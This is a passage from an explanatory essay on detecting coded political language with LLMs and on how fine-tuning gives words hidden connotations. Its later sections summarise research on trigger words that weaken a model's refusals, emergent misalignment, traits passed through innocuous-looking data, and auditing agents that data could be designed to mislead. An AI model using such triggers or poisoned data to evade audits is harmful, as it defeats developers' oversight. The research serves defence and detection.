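Guessing would give about 50% on the first question, so the workers, who were not experts, did only moderately better than chance. Expertise seems to make a large difference. Two of the researchers labelled the test sentences separately and discarded fewer than five over disagreements.

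Kruk and colleagues then made the task easier. They told the model which word to consider and what its coded meaning was, gave it about ten sentences containing the word, and asked which ones used it as code. They repeated the question and kept only the answers that stayed the same. GPT-4 did best, and about 96% of the sentences it selected from a small labelled set were coded.

They applied this method to 100,000 passages from Reddit and the records of Congress. Every passage contained a term from the glossary, so a keyword search would have returned them all. GPT-4 selected 16,550, which became the Silent Signals dataset. The other passages may also include coded language, because the method leaves out doubtful cases.

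When the researchers checked 400 of the selected passages by hand, 85.3% were correct. The figure may be lower because coded uses were rarer in the real passages than in the test set, which reduces precision even if the model identifies them equally well. Some of the errors were also debatable. For example, the glossary lists "terrorist" as code for Muslims, but some Reddit users used it to mean liberals. Counting such cases as correct raises the figure to 89.4%.

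Most of the remaining errors involved people who referred to a coded meaning without endorsing it. In 2001, for instance, Representative Cynthia McKinney warned that Muslims feared America's "terrorist campaign" would become a war against Islam. Moderators have the same trouble with quotations. Meta lets people repeat a slur to condemn it, but may remove the post if their intention is unclear.

#### Who is speaking, where and when

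The dataset records the date of each passage, along with the subreddit (a themed forum) for Reddit posts and the speaker and party for congressional speeches. GPT-4 received only the sentences, without these details, which can in many cases settle whether a term is coded.

Some coded words come from the group they are now used against. "Goy" is a Yiddish word for a non-Jew that antisemites have adopted as a signal to one another, so its meaning may depend on who is speaking. The community also matters because the base rate of coded use varies between communities, as in the example of the forum where 30% of uses are coded.

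The date can matter as much as either. The glossary researchers tracked who mentioned Willie Horton in Congress. In 1988 the speakers who did so were very conservative, but soon afterwards more liberal ones began to use the name. By then the Horton advertisement had become a well-known example of a racist appeal, so many of these speakers were presumably criticising it. A detector that ignored the date could easily confuse them with the people they were criticising.

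Context of this kind can also lead to unfair decisions. If a platform treats a phrase as code mainly because of who wrote it, it can remove one person's post and leave up the same sentence from someone else. The person whose post is removed may have joined a forum to argue with its regulars.

#### How more recent models do

GPT-3, GPT-4 and the early Gemini are now several generations old. Newer tests mostly cover coded language in general, including respellings and emojis as well as dog whistles. Firoozfar and colleagues asked three models in use in 2026 whether each of 2,000 English posts contained coded language. They asked once with only basic instructions and a few examples, and once with a detailed list of ways people disguise words. They repeated the test on 800 Chinese Google Maps reviews, about half of them coded. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

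| | English, no list | English, with list | Chinese, no list | Chinese, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 84.3 | 58.3 | 70.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 71.9 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8 | 82.8 | 54.9 | 62.9 |

Without the list, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 did little better than chance on the Chinese reviews. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), another test on coded Chinese reviews, found no single best model. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded language but raised more false alarms, while a small Qwen model's flags were most often correct.

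The type of disguise also affected detection. With the list, GPT-5.4 correctly flagged 94% of the English posts with altered spellings, but only 71% of those that gave an existing word or symbol a new meaning. Ordinary-looking words are still among the hardest codes to notice. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) describes a similar gap in hate speech detection, where many systems that catch explicit hate fail on subtler forms.

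These scores would look worse on a real platform. Judging from the published averages, GPT-5.4 with the list caught about 77% of the coded English posts and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. If only 2% of posts were coded, roughly one flag in seven would be correct. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers chose many of their posts for containing suspicious words, and random posts would cause fewer false alarms. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend the method only for a first screening, with people or other programs deciding what to do about the results.

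### Discovering a new code

A list of known codes leaves out newly invented ones. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could find the missing entries. They gave each system a collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles in them, and asked it to find the rest.

The older methods look for words that appear in contexts similar to those of known dog whistles. Sasse and colleagues built EarShot, a system that compares whole posts instead. It finds the posts most similar to those with known dog whistles. It then either prompts a language model to list any dog whistles in the posts it found, or discards the posts that seem harmless and extracts the important words from the rest.

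The table shows precision and recall, in per cent, for the best version of each method. The Reddit posts came from Silent Signals, so all of them contained a dog whistle. Gab is a social network popular with the far right. The Twitter collection was the most realistic, with six million posts without a known dog whistle and one million with one.

| | Similar words | EarShot, model lists the codes | EarShot, discards harmless posts first |
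|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5.5 / 8.4 | 20.3 / 56.3 | 14.9 / 13.5 |
| Gab | 1.6 / 4.1 | 3.0 / 13.6 | 14.8 / 1.7 |
| Twitter | 3.0 / 1.5 | 0.9 / 60.3 | 10.0 / 1.5 |

On Twitter, the language model found 60% of the missing dog whistles, but a human reviewer would have had to check more than a hundred suggestions for each correct one. Discarding harmless-looking posts first made the suggestions about ten times as reliable, but the system then found only about one in 70 of the missing dog whistles. Dog whistles often look harmless, so this kind of filter removes many of them. On Gab, what remained was mostly open slurs.

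The systems had particular trouble with emojis, usually innocent phrases such as "Federal Reserve", and recent codes. They often missed "jogger", for example, which racists began to use for black people in 2020 after white men killed Ahmaud Arbery while he was jogging.

The test may be too hard because it counts a suggestion as correct only if it is in the glossary, so a system that found a new dog whistle would lose points for it. It may also be too easy, because the language models may have seen the glossary or articles about its entries during training and partly remembered the answers. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, and a current model would probably do better.

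Information about the community seems to help a great deal. To build their test, de Kock and colleagues used a method that looks at who uses a word and how its use changes over time, which produced 3,050 candidate words for each forum. Experts accepted 1,401 (46%) for Incels and 399 (13%) for Stormfront, far better than one in a hundred. The comparison is not quite fair, since the method looked for any vocabulary typical of the forum, and many of the Incels words were obvious inventions built from the same few parts, such as "gymcel", which are easier to notice than an ordinary word like "cosmopolitan".

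*New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) combines language models with web search to judge newly coined Chinese expressions. This should help once somebody has explained a new term online. Before that, a search would mostly find people using the term, and the model would have to work out its second meaning from their posts.

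## How fine-tuning gives a word a connotation

A moderator who sees an unfamiliar code word has to work out its second meaning from the posts that use it. A language model trained on the same posts can learn that meaning without anyone looking for it, because a word that often appears with rude text helps the model predict rude text.

### One association, step by step

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on pairs of requests and replies. In half of the examples, the request contains the made-up word "blick" and the reply is rude, starting with "Ugh". In the other half, the request does not contain "blick" and the reply starts with a polite "Sure". No example explains what "blick" means.

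The training program corrects the model token by token, as in pretraining. After each prediction, it continues from the real text rather than the model's guess. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, it averages the errors over a batch of text, then calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect that average to find which way to adjust the parameter.

A toy model with two parameters shows the effect on "blick". Let the model choose only between "Ugh" and "Sure", and let the probability of "Ugh" be

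*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)),

where the score *s* is *b* + *m* if the request contains "blick" and just *b* if it doesn't. At the start *b* is −2.2 and *m* is 0, so the model gives "Ugh" a probability of 0.10 either way.

The first example contains "blick" and the reply starts with "Ugh", so the error is −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. For this model, the correction is proportional to the gap between the prediction and the right answer, which is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. With a step size of 0.5, the program raises both *b* and *m* by 0.45. The second example has no "blick" and a polite reply. The program lowers *b* by 0.07 but doesn't change *m*, because *m* wasn't used in that prediction. The table shows what happens as the two kinds of example alternate.

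| Examples so far | *b* | *m* | "Ugh" with "blick" | "Ugh" without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One rude | −1.75 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| One rude, one polite | −1.82 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Ten of each | −1.09 | 2.38 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

After twenty examples, "blick" has become a strong sign of rudeness. The model has also become somewhat ruder to everyone, because the rude examples raised *b* as well. More examples of both kinds would gradually undo this.

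A real model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that training can adjust, and processes these lists with billions of parameters that all tokens share, rather than with one reserved for "blick". Correcting the prediction for one example therefore changes the predictions for others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses this effect, which depends on how similarly the model processes the two examples. For example, training on one rude reply also makes similar replies more likely.

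### New words and old ones

A model can learn a new word from examples even if training changes only that word's embedding. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added made-up words to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and kept all its existing parameters fixed. In one experiment, the training requests used a made-up word to ask for a certain kind of answer, and the target replies were one sentence long. The examples never described the word.

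Gemma's answers to the researchers' questions normally averaged about 43 sentences, and the replies in the training data averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap. Across seven such words, for qualities such as flattery or wrong answers, the average was 92%.

The researchers also asked Gemma what the words meant. Replacing the words in requests with its longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, so the model could often describe what it had learned. But one of its synonyms for the single-sentence word, "lack", surprised them. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply fell to 15.8 sentences. The same request cut the median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

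Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that means brevity to models but not to people. The term may overstate the difference between models and people, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing from it. Still, nobody would find this use of "lack" by studying how people talk, whereas political code words have a community that uses them.

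Words that a model already knows can also spread into new contexts. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. One text was a fanciful passage about hurricanes which said that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model also used "vermilion" for sand, human skin and polluted water, none of which the passage mentioned.

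The spread was much weaker when the test questions had a different theme, such as countries or jobs instead of colours. It also depended on how surprising the word was in the original text. Words the model had given a probability below about one in a thousand spread to other contexts, while more predictable words hardly did. This relationship was already visible after the model had trained on a text three times.

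To test whether surprise was responsible, Sun and colleagues rewrote some of the texts to make the important word less surprising. The typical spread fell by 75% in one family of models and by about half in two others, although the models still learned the original text. This is good evidence that surprise matters, but the researchers could not explain why. Their measure also detects only whether the model uses a word more often, not whether the word has acquired a pleasant or unpleasant connotation, as "cause" has for English readers.

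### A token that predicts rudeness

In *Concept Poisoning* (August 2025), safety researchers Betley, Cocola and colleagues tried to use such associations as a measuring tool. A model that behaves badly may lie when asked about it directly, so they looked for a question whose answer it would be unlikely to disguise. In their imaginary example, a model is trained on stories in which characters who meet friendly AIs wear green shirts and evil robots drive blue cars. Its developers then keep asking for its favourite colour, and a change from green to blue might be a reason to investigate.

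Their experiment used rudeness as a harmless substitute for worse behaviour. They first trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to answer rudely whenever a request began with a trigger word. They then gave the model passages with simple tasks, such as counting the sentences, and trained it to start its reply with the meaningless letters "TT" if the passage was rude. In this second stage, the trigger word never appeared and the model's replies were polite. If "TT" meant only "this passage is rude", it would have nothing to do with whether the model itself was rude.

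The researchers then asked 100 factual questions, with and without the trigger word, and recorded the probability that the reply would start with "TT". This probability was higher when the model was about to be rude. To check that "TT" was not a sign of just any unusual tone, they trained a second model to associate it with excessive enthusiasm. In that model, the trigger word did not raise the probability.

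They summarised the result as an AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. Here, the AUC is the chance that a random question that will get a rude answer has a higher probability of "TT" than a random question that will get a polite one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The AUC was 0.787, so the probability of "TT" was higher for the question with the rude answer in about 79% of such pairs.

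The researchers did not try to improve this first attempt or compare it with simpler methods. Replies that began with "Look" or "Yeah" also became more likely before rudeness appeared, and might have predicted it just as well. It is also unclear what "TT" was detecting, because earlier training had linked the trigger word to rudeness and the model may have treated the word itself as rude text. In either case, the association had spread beyond its examples, none of which linked "TT" to the trigger word or to a rude reply.

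#### When the word already leans one way

The same researchers tried to find out whether a model thinks it is being tested. They trained GPT-4.1 to associate "esk" with tests and "elm" with real use. The training texts discussed both in general, without showing typical requests of either kind. They then gave the model requests from standard test collections and from real conversations, and compared the probabilities of the two tokens at the start of its reply. After they tuned the cutoff, this method classified about 65% of the requests correctly.

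They then trained another model with the meanings swapped, so that "elm" stood for tests and "esk" for real use. Accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance. The swap should have made no difference if the fine-tuning data alone had determined what the tokens meant.

Before this training, GPT-4.1 already favoured "esk" over "elm" when answering questions from two well-known tests. The first arrangement matched this preference and the second went against it. Betley and colleagues concluded that the 65% figure probably overstated how well the model had learned the new association.

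Tokens that mean nothing to a person can therefore already have a connotation for a model. GPT-4.1 had this connotation before fine-tuning, just as the churchgoer knew the hymn before hearing Bush's speech.

The researchers eventually dropped the project. Their results were weak, and the extra training changed the model they wanted to examine. Comparing the probabilities of words such as "evaluation" and "deployment" in the original model was a simpler method, and one of the researchers later wrote in a comment that it also gave 65%.

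### One direction inside the model

When a model reads a text, each of its layers holds a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, for every token. These vectors make up the model's internal state. Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding the same vector, called a steering vector, to its internal state each time it runs. A steering vector might, for example, make the model more cautious whatever the subject.

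*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning often does much the same thing. The experiments used Gemma 3 12B and LoRA, a training method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In one task, the model learned to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one. The examples did not label which option was risky, but the trained model could describe its own attitude to risk.

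To see what training had changed, the researchers confined the addition to a single layer and recorded the vector it contributed to the model's internal state at 40 tokens. Twenty tokens came from a training example about a risky choice and 20 from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. The researchers compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Nearly all the pairs scored close to 1 or −1, so the addition was pushing the internal state along almost the same line in both texts.

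For the model trained to play safe, they also looked up the vocabulary words closest to this direction. The top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and "clarinet", along with words for reduction in Chinese, Kannada and Russian. Directions from the other tasks matched no recognisable theme.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as caution and uses them for many purposes, and that fine-tuning pushes the model towards one of these representations. This would explain why narrow training can affect answers on other subjects. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the first of these claims. Directions for character traits appear early in pretraining and still steer the finished model.

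A later study, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), also supports the added-direction account. It examined harmless preferences, such as a liking for cats, passed on through lists of numbers. The researchers extracted the direction that a model had learned from such lists. Adding it to the original model produced much of the same preference, and undoing the change along that one direction in the trained model removed more than half of the preference. The effect was weaker and less consistent when they trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, so the account may partly reflect the training method.

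A single direction does not capture everything that a model can learn. *Beyond Owls* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with a model given a single steering vector on a counting task. For counts outside the training range, the fine-tuned model was right 11.1% of the time and the model with the steering vector 0.0%. An attitude such as caution may be easier to reduce to one direction than a skill such as counting. If so, a single direction should describe connotations fairly well.

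#### Whether different models learn the same direction

Detection would be easier if every model that learned a given association moved in the same direction, because researchers could find that direction once and look for it in other models. Evidence from Wang and colleagues suggests that this may not happen. In another of their tasks, a model had to learn what a simple mathematical function does from examples that called it only by a random six-letter name. The researchers trained a steering vector directly on this task five times, from different random starting points. The five vectors had low similarity to one another. They were also unlike the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's internal state for the function's real name and for the random one.

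However, this result concerns steering vectors for one function, and traits may behave differently. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) examined models that other researchers had fine-tuned separately on bad advice about medicine, money or sport. These models did share a direction, with a similarity of 0.90 against a baseline of 0.11. Nadaf studied only one original model, so this does not settle the matter either.

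The two results are compatible if the original model already has a direction for recklessness, while a function with a random name can get its meaning in many equally good ways. A trait's direction might then be fairly predictable, but the way a made-up marker produces the trait might not be.

#### How a fixed push can depend on a marker

If fine-tuning pushes every text in the same direction, it is hard to see how a model could be rude only when it reads "blick". Wang and colleagues studied a similar case in which a model learned to take risks only when a trigger was present. A fixed steering vector classified nearly all new examples of the kind used in training correctly. They had expected it to fail because they added it whether or not the trigger was present.

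Their tentative explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The steering vector may make the model attend to the trigger if it is present, which leads the model to choose the risky option. Without the trigger, the vector has little effect. The evidence for this is preliminary. Both this model and one trained with LoRA failed a broader test of whether they could report having such a trigger.

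### Learning by contrast

In the "blick" example, the polite replies helped make "blick" a sign of rudeness, because they showed that requests without it get a civil answer. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a model learned an association only if the training data included such a contrast.

Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for users called Michael. They had the same model continue lists for users with other names or no name, without that instruction. They kept only replies that were lists of whole numbers, so no example contained a German word. They then fine-tuned the original model on these examples and gave it ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story.

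| Training examples | German replies to Michael | German replies to others |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 lists for Michael | 0% | 0% |
| The same 5,000, plus 100,000 lists for other users | 72.0% | 0% |

The result is surprising because the additional lists had nothing to do with German and could have obscured whatever Michael's lists contained. The longer training they required doesn't explain it, since a model trained on Michael's lists alone for the same number of steps still never answered in German.

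Clarke and colleagues think this happens because Michael's lists are ambiguous. Each one combines the name with the task of continuing numbers, so either could explain what is unusual about the replies. The other lists involve the same task but nothing unusual, which makes the name the better explanation. Someone who feels ill after eating strawberries and cream can likewise suspect the strawberries if cream alone has never made them ill.

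The researchers point out a similar effect in the psychology of conditioning. If two signals always come before an event, a strong association between one signal and the event limits what an animal learns about the other. When the first signal then appears without the event, its association weakens and the second signal's association can strengthen. Contrast may also help people learn the connotations of political words. Someone who often hears contempt for "welfare", but hears "assistance for the poor" discussed calmly, has reason to connect the contempt with the word rather than the subject.

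#### A regression with two features

A small calculation shows how contrast can have this effect. Suppose that each training example has up to two features, the task and the marker, and that a model predicts how much of the trait it will show by adding up a weight for each feature present. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

(sum of squared prediction errors) + (penalty) × (sum of squared weights).

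The penalty discourages large weights, much as fine-tuning tends to keep a model close to where it started. Here it is 1.

Start with 10 examples that have both features and show the trait, which counts as 1. If there were no penalty, any two weights that add up to 1 would fit perfectly, including 1 and 0. The penalty favours an even split, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0². It also makes both weights slightly smaller. If each weight is *w*, the quantity to minimise is

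10(1 − 2*w*)² + 2*w*²,

which is lowest at *w* = 10/21, or about 0.48.

Now add 90 examples that have the task but neither the marker nor the trait. With *t* for the task's weight and *k* for the marker's, the quantity to minimise becomes

10(1 − *t* − *k*)² + 90*t*² + *t*² + *k*².

Setting its slopes to zero gives 101*t* + 10*k* = 10 and 10*t* + 11*k* = 10, so *t* ≈ 0.01 and *k* ≈ 0.90.

| Predicted amount of the trait | 10 examples | 10 examples plus 90 without the marker |
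|---|---|---|
| Task and marker together | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Task only | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Marker only | 0.48 | 0.90 |

The prediction for the original ten examples has hardly changed, but predictions have changed for examples with only one of the features, such as a request for a story from someone called Michael. Adding ninety examples with neither feature would have had no effect, because the prediction for them is zero whatever the weights are.

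#### How the researchers' model differs

The calculation treats the task and the marker as equally prominent. Clarke and colleagues also use ridge regression, but they assume that a model represents the task much more strongly than a mere name. A strong feature needs only a small weight to explain the same behaviour, so the penalty favours blaming the task. When all the examples involve the same task, their formula for the share of the trait that the model attributes to the name is

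*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n* + *c*/(*a* + *k*)),

where *n* is now the number of examples with the name and *k* the number without it. The penalty has the same effect as a few imaginary examples without the trait, *a* of them with only the task and *c* with only the name. In the calculation above *a* and *c* are both 1, and the formula gives the same 0.48 and 0.90.

For the real experiment, the researchers illustrate the formula with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. For 5,000 lists with the name, *L* is then about 0.03 without the contrasting lists and 0.76 with 100,000 of them. The unequal features therefore explain why the real model trained only on Michael's lists never answered him in German. In the simpler version, where the features are equal, that model should already have attributed about half of the trait to the name.

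The closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72.0% means little, because the researchers chose the constants for illustration and *L* is not a percentage of German replies. The formula also wrongly implies that the name's share stays small without contrast, no matter how many of Michael's lists the model sees. A different model, Gemma, learned to answer Michael in German from his lists alone when there were enough of them. Clarke and colleagues therefore call their explanation a simplified hypothesis.

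#### Looking for German inside the model

The models' internal states provide more direct evidence. The researchers first measured how the instruction to answer in German changed the original model's state, and found a change of size 736. They then measured how far fine-tuning had moved two models in that direction. They had trained one on 100,000 of Michael's lists and the other on 5,000 of them plus 100,000 contrasting lists.

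| Change in internal state | Michael's lists only | With contrasting lists |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with "Michael": total size | 230 | 708 |
| Prompts with "Michael": part towards German | 100 | 600 |
| Prompts with other names: total size | 194 | 207 |
| Prompts with other names: part towards German | 51 | about 29 |

In the second model, the name "Michael" has nearly the same effect as an instruction to speak German. The change it causes has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the German direction. This fits the idea that fine-tuning adds a direction, and shows that contrast can make the addition depend on a name. The first model had moved slightly towards German for everyone, although this was not visible in its replies. These figures come from one layer of two models, so they illustrate the explanation more than they prove it.

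The experiment shows a weakness in any check that judges examples separately. Michael's 5,000 lists were the same in both datasets, but the model learned to speak German from them in only one. Even someone who trained a model on these lists alone and tested it thoroughly would have concluded that they were harmless.

### A word that stands for approval

Rudeness and German are harmless substitutes for the more serious possibility that a model learns to treat an ordinary-looking word as approval of harmful things. In January 2026, Xie, Song and Luo published experiments showing that such an association can weaken a model's refusals.

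This would be a connotation in the usual sense, and the word could keep its ordinary meaning. English speakers define "cause" correctly but still react to it as slightly unpleasant, and a model might likewise define the word correctly while treating it as a sign of permission. A person reading the word in a request would see nothing wrong with it, and a user could include it by accident, like the candidate who repeats "law and order" without knowing its history.

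The model may or may not be able to describe the association. Hewitt and colleagues' models often gave a usable description of a new word, but Betley and colleagues based their method on the observation that models can learn patterns they cannot put into words. Part of the word's effect might also come from earlier training, as it did with "esk", and searching the fine-tuning data would not reveal that part.

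## What a dataset teaches that no single example shows, and how to find it

A company can use a content filter to check whether each training example is acceptable, but it also needs to know how the model will behave after training on all of them. In several experiments, examples that looked harmless or only narrowly flawed changed a model far more than anyone reading them would have guessed. Researchers are therefore developing checks that examine the whole dataset, the trained model or both.

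### A narrow fault that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write computer code with security flaws. The trained model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and suggested violence to people who wanted to make money quickly. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers did not want, especially harmful ones. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues count misalignment as emergent only if it appears outside the subject of the training data and is not just a loss of ability. By this definition, a model that gives bad medical advice after being trained on bad medical advice is not showing emergent misalignment.

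*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear with secure code, or with insecure code presented as educational, so the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause it. This suggests that the model learned from what the examples implied about someone who would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study found 20% misaligned answers on eight questions its researchers had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both of their training runs.

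Misalignment appeared late in training, usually after the model had nearly mastered the coding task. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping training earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

A check for one kind of misbehaviour can easily miss another. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in what they did wrong. Researchers still disagree about why misbehaviour spreads. Some think training strengthens a misaligned character already present in the model, others emphasize the intentions that the data imply, and others point to the training process.

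### Old bird names and a 19th-century character

A good code reviewer could at least have found the security flaws. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to respond to requests for a bird species with archaic names taken from John James Audubon, the 19th-century painter of American birds. Clarke and colleagues describe the result as a broad 19th-century persona. Anyone who looked up one of the training answers would have found a real bird with an old-fashioned name.

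The effect was much weaker in a model with public parameters, and not significant in Qwen3-8B, the small model that later learned to answer Michael in German. So different models can learn different things from the same dataset.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them. This idea could explain both results. If it is right, each example is a small piece of evidence about which character is speaking.

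Some invented numbers show how small pieces of evidence could add up. Suppose that the odds of a 19th-century speaker start at one to a million, and that such a speaker is three times as likely as a modern one to give each old name. Every example then multiplies the odds by three:

odds after *n* examples = 3ⁿ / 1,000,000.

The probability that the speaker is from the 19th century is about 6% after 10 examples, 93% after 15 and more than 99.9% after 20. A filter that assesses each example separately would measure only a threefold likelihood ratio, which is weak evidence.

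The calculation compares only two characters, but a modern birdwatcher who loves old names would fit the data just as well as a Victorian, and adding more old names would not distinguish them. Which one the model adopts would depend on the probability it assigned to each before fine-tuning. Differences in those starting probabilities could explain why GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B reacted so differently, though nobody has shown that models update probabilities in this way.

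### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

The owl-loving model's lists of numbers give a reader even fewer clues than the bird names. Researchers call it subliminal learning when a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through unrelated data that the teacher wrote and the student trained on. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

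An earlier account of the work, *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), describes several attempts to find the trait in the data, none of which worked reliably. The researchers asked language models to classify the examples, tested whether a model would pick up the trait from examples in its prompt, and read many of the lists themselves.

The trait usually didn't pass between unrelated models. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano affected other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model. In the published version, Cloud and colleagues write that the condition for transfer is that the starting models are the same "or behaviourally matched". The lists therefore don't contain a general code for owls that a sufficiently clever reader could learn.

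The researchers also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If teacher and student start with the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher. A toy model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows the idea. Let a higher *a* make the model fonder of owls, and let both parameters affect the numbers it writes, through the score

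0.6*a* + 0.8*b*.

The student starts with both parameters at 0. The teacher is a copy with *a* raised to 1, so its score is 0.6. When the student trains to match that score, the correction to each parameter is proportional to the error and to the parameter's influence on the score. With a step size of 0.5, *a* rises by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18 and *b* by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. Learning to write the teacher's numbers has therefore increased the student's preference for owls. In an unrelated model, the parameters that affect the numbers might not affect its preference for owls.

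The theorem guarantees the direction of the change, but not that it will be large enough to notice. Nature Asia reports that the researchers say the detailed mechanism is unclear and the traits they chose were simple. Cloud and colleagues recommend checking where training data came from. A developer who knows that a suspect model generated a dataset can avoid training a closely related model on it, even if the data look clean.

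Readable text can also pass a check and cause harm. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic stress test in which the data passed screening but still misaligned a small research model.

### Giving an auditor the data and both models

Companies that offer fine-tuning can examine the customer's file, the model before training and the model after it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave all three to an auditing agent, a language model that chooses which tools to use and in what order. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, ended each audit by scoring the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10.

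The researchers audited eight harmful fine-tuning jobs and five harmless ones, 20 times each. OpenAI's moderation model had flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets. In one of the others, it had flagged innocent passages, including a reflection on death, but none of the examples that caused the harm.

Testing the trained models with standard harmful requests was not enough either, because some misbehaved only when a request resembled their training data. An auditor can look for such a pattern in the data and then test it on both the original and fine-tuned models. For example, it might notice that many requests in the German-speaking model's training data came from Michael, introduce itself as Michael to both models, and find that only the fine-tuned one replied in German.

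The table compares different sets of tools. The middle columns give the percentage of harmful audits the agent caught when the cutoff allowed false alarms in 1% or 5% of harmless audits. An AUC of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| What the agent could use | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.563 |
| A standard safety test | 19.4 | 29.4 | 0.761 |
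| The training data | 23.1 | 43.1 | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 20.3 | 40.4 | 0.788 |
| Data, questions and the standard test | 35.6 | 58.8 | 0.849 |
| Data, questions and a test adapted to the data | 47.7 | 57.6 | 0.865 |
| Data, questions and a summary of the whole file | 43.7 | 51.1 | 0.833 |
| Data, questions, adapted test and summary | 4.2 | 59.5 | 0.811 |
| All of these and the ability to run code | 56.2 | 60.1 | 0.811 |

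The training data were the most useful single source. An agent that could only question the models did little better than guessing, presumably because it didn't know what to ask. The summary helped an agent with access to the data find a few harmful examples in a large file, which it would probably have missed by reading only a sample.

The 1% column is less reliable than it looks because there were only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so 1% is a single false alarm. With all its tools, the agent caught the harmful job in 90 of 160 audits when allowed that one false alarm, but it would have caught only 10 if none were allowed. Running code seems to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2%, but it made almost no difference at 5% false alarms, so most of the jump probably comes from the scores of one or two harmless audits.

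Extra tools also led the agent to give harmless jobs higher scores, sometimes with good reason. A model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very coherently. In another case, the agent rated a dataset about proteins and disease as dangerous because it mistook the contents for false medical information.

The agent caught subliminal learning least often, and when it did, it was often because the wording of the requests looked suspicious, not because it had found the trait in the numbers. Egler and colleagues also expect that people who know about the agent could design data to mislead it, although their own attempts to distract it failed.

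Repeated audits caught far more harmful cases than single ones. In one version, a second-level auditor read the reports of ten ordinary audits and then investigated further. Using only the data and questions to both models, it caught 49.4% of harmful cases without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. An audit with these tools cost about $1 and the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so ten audits would add less than a tenth to the price.

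### What the false alarms would mean in practice

Harmful jobs made up more than half of this test, but they are presumably rare among real customers. As with coded posts on a social network, most alarms can then be false even if the detector seldom makes mistakes. Suppose that one fine-tuning job in 1,000 is harmful and a company runs 100,000 of them. The agent would flag

- 100 × 0.562 ≈ 56 harmful jobs, and
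- 99,900 × 0.01 = 999 harmless ones.

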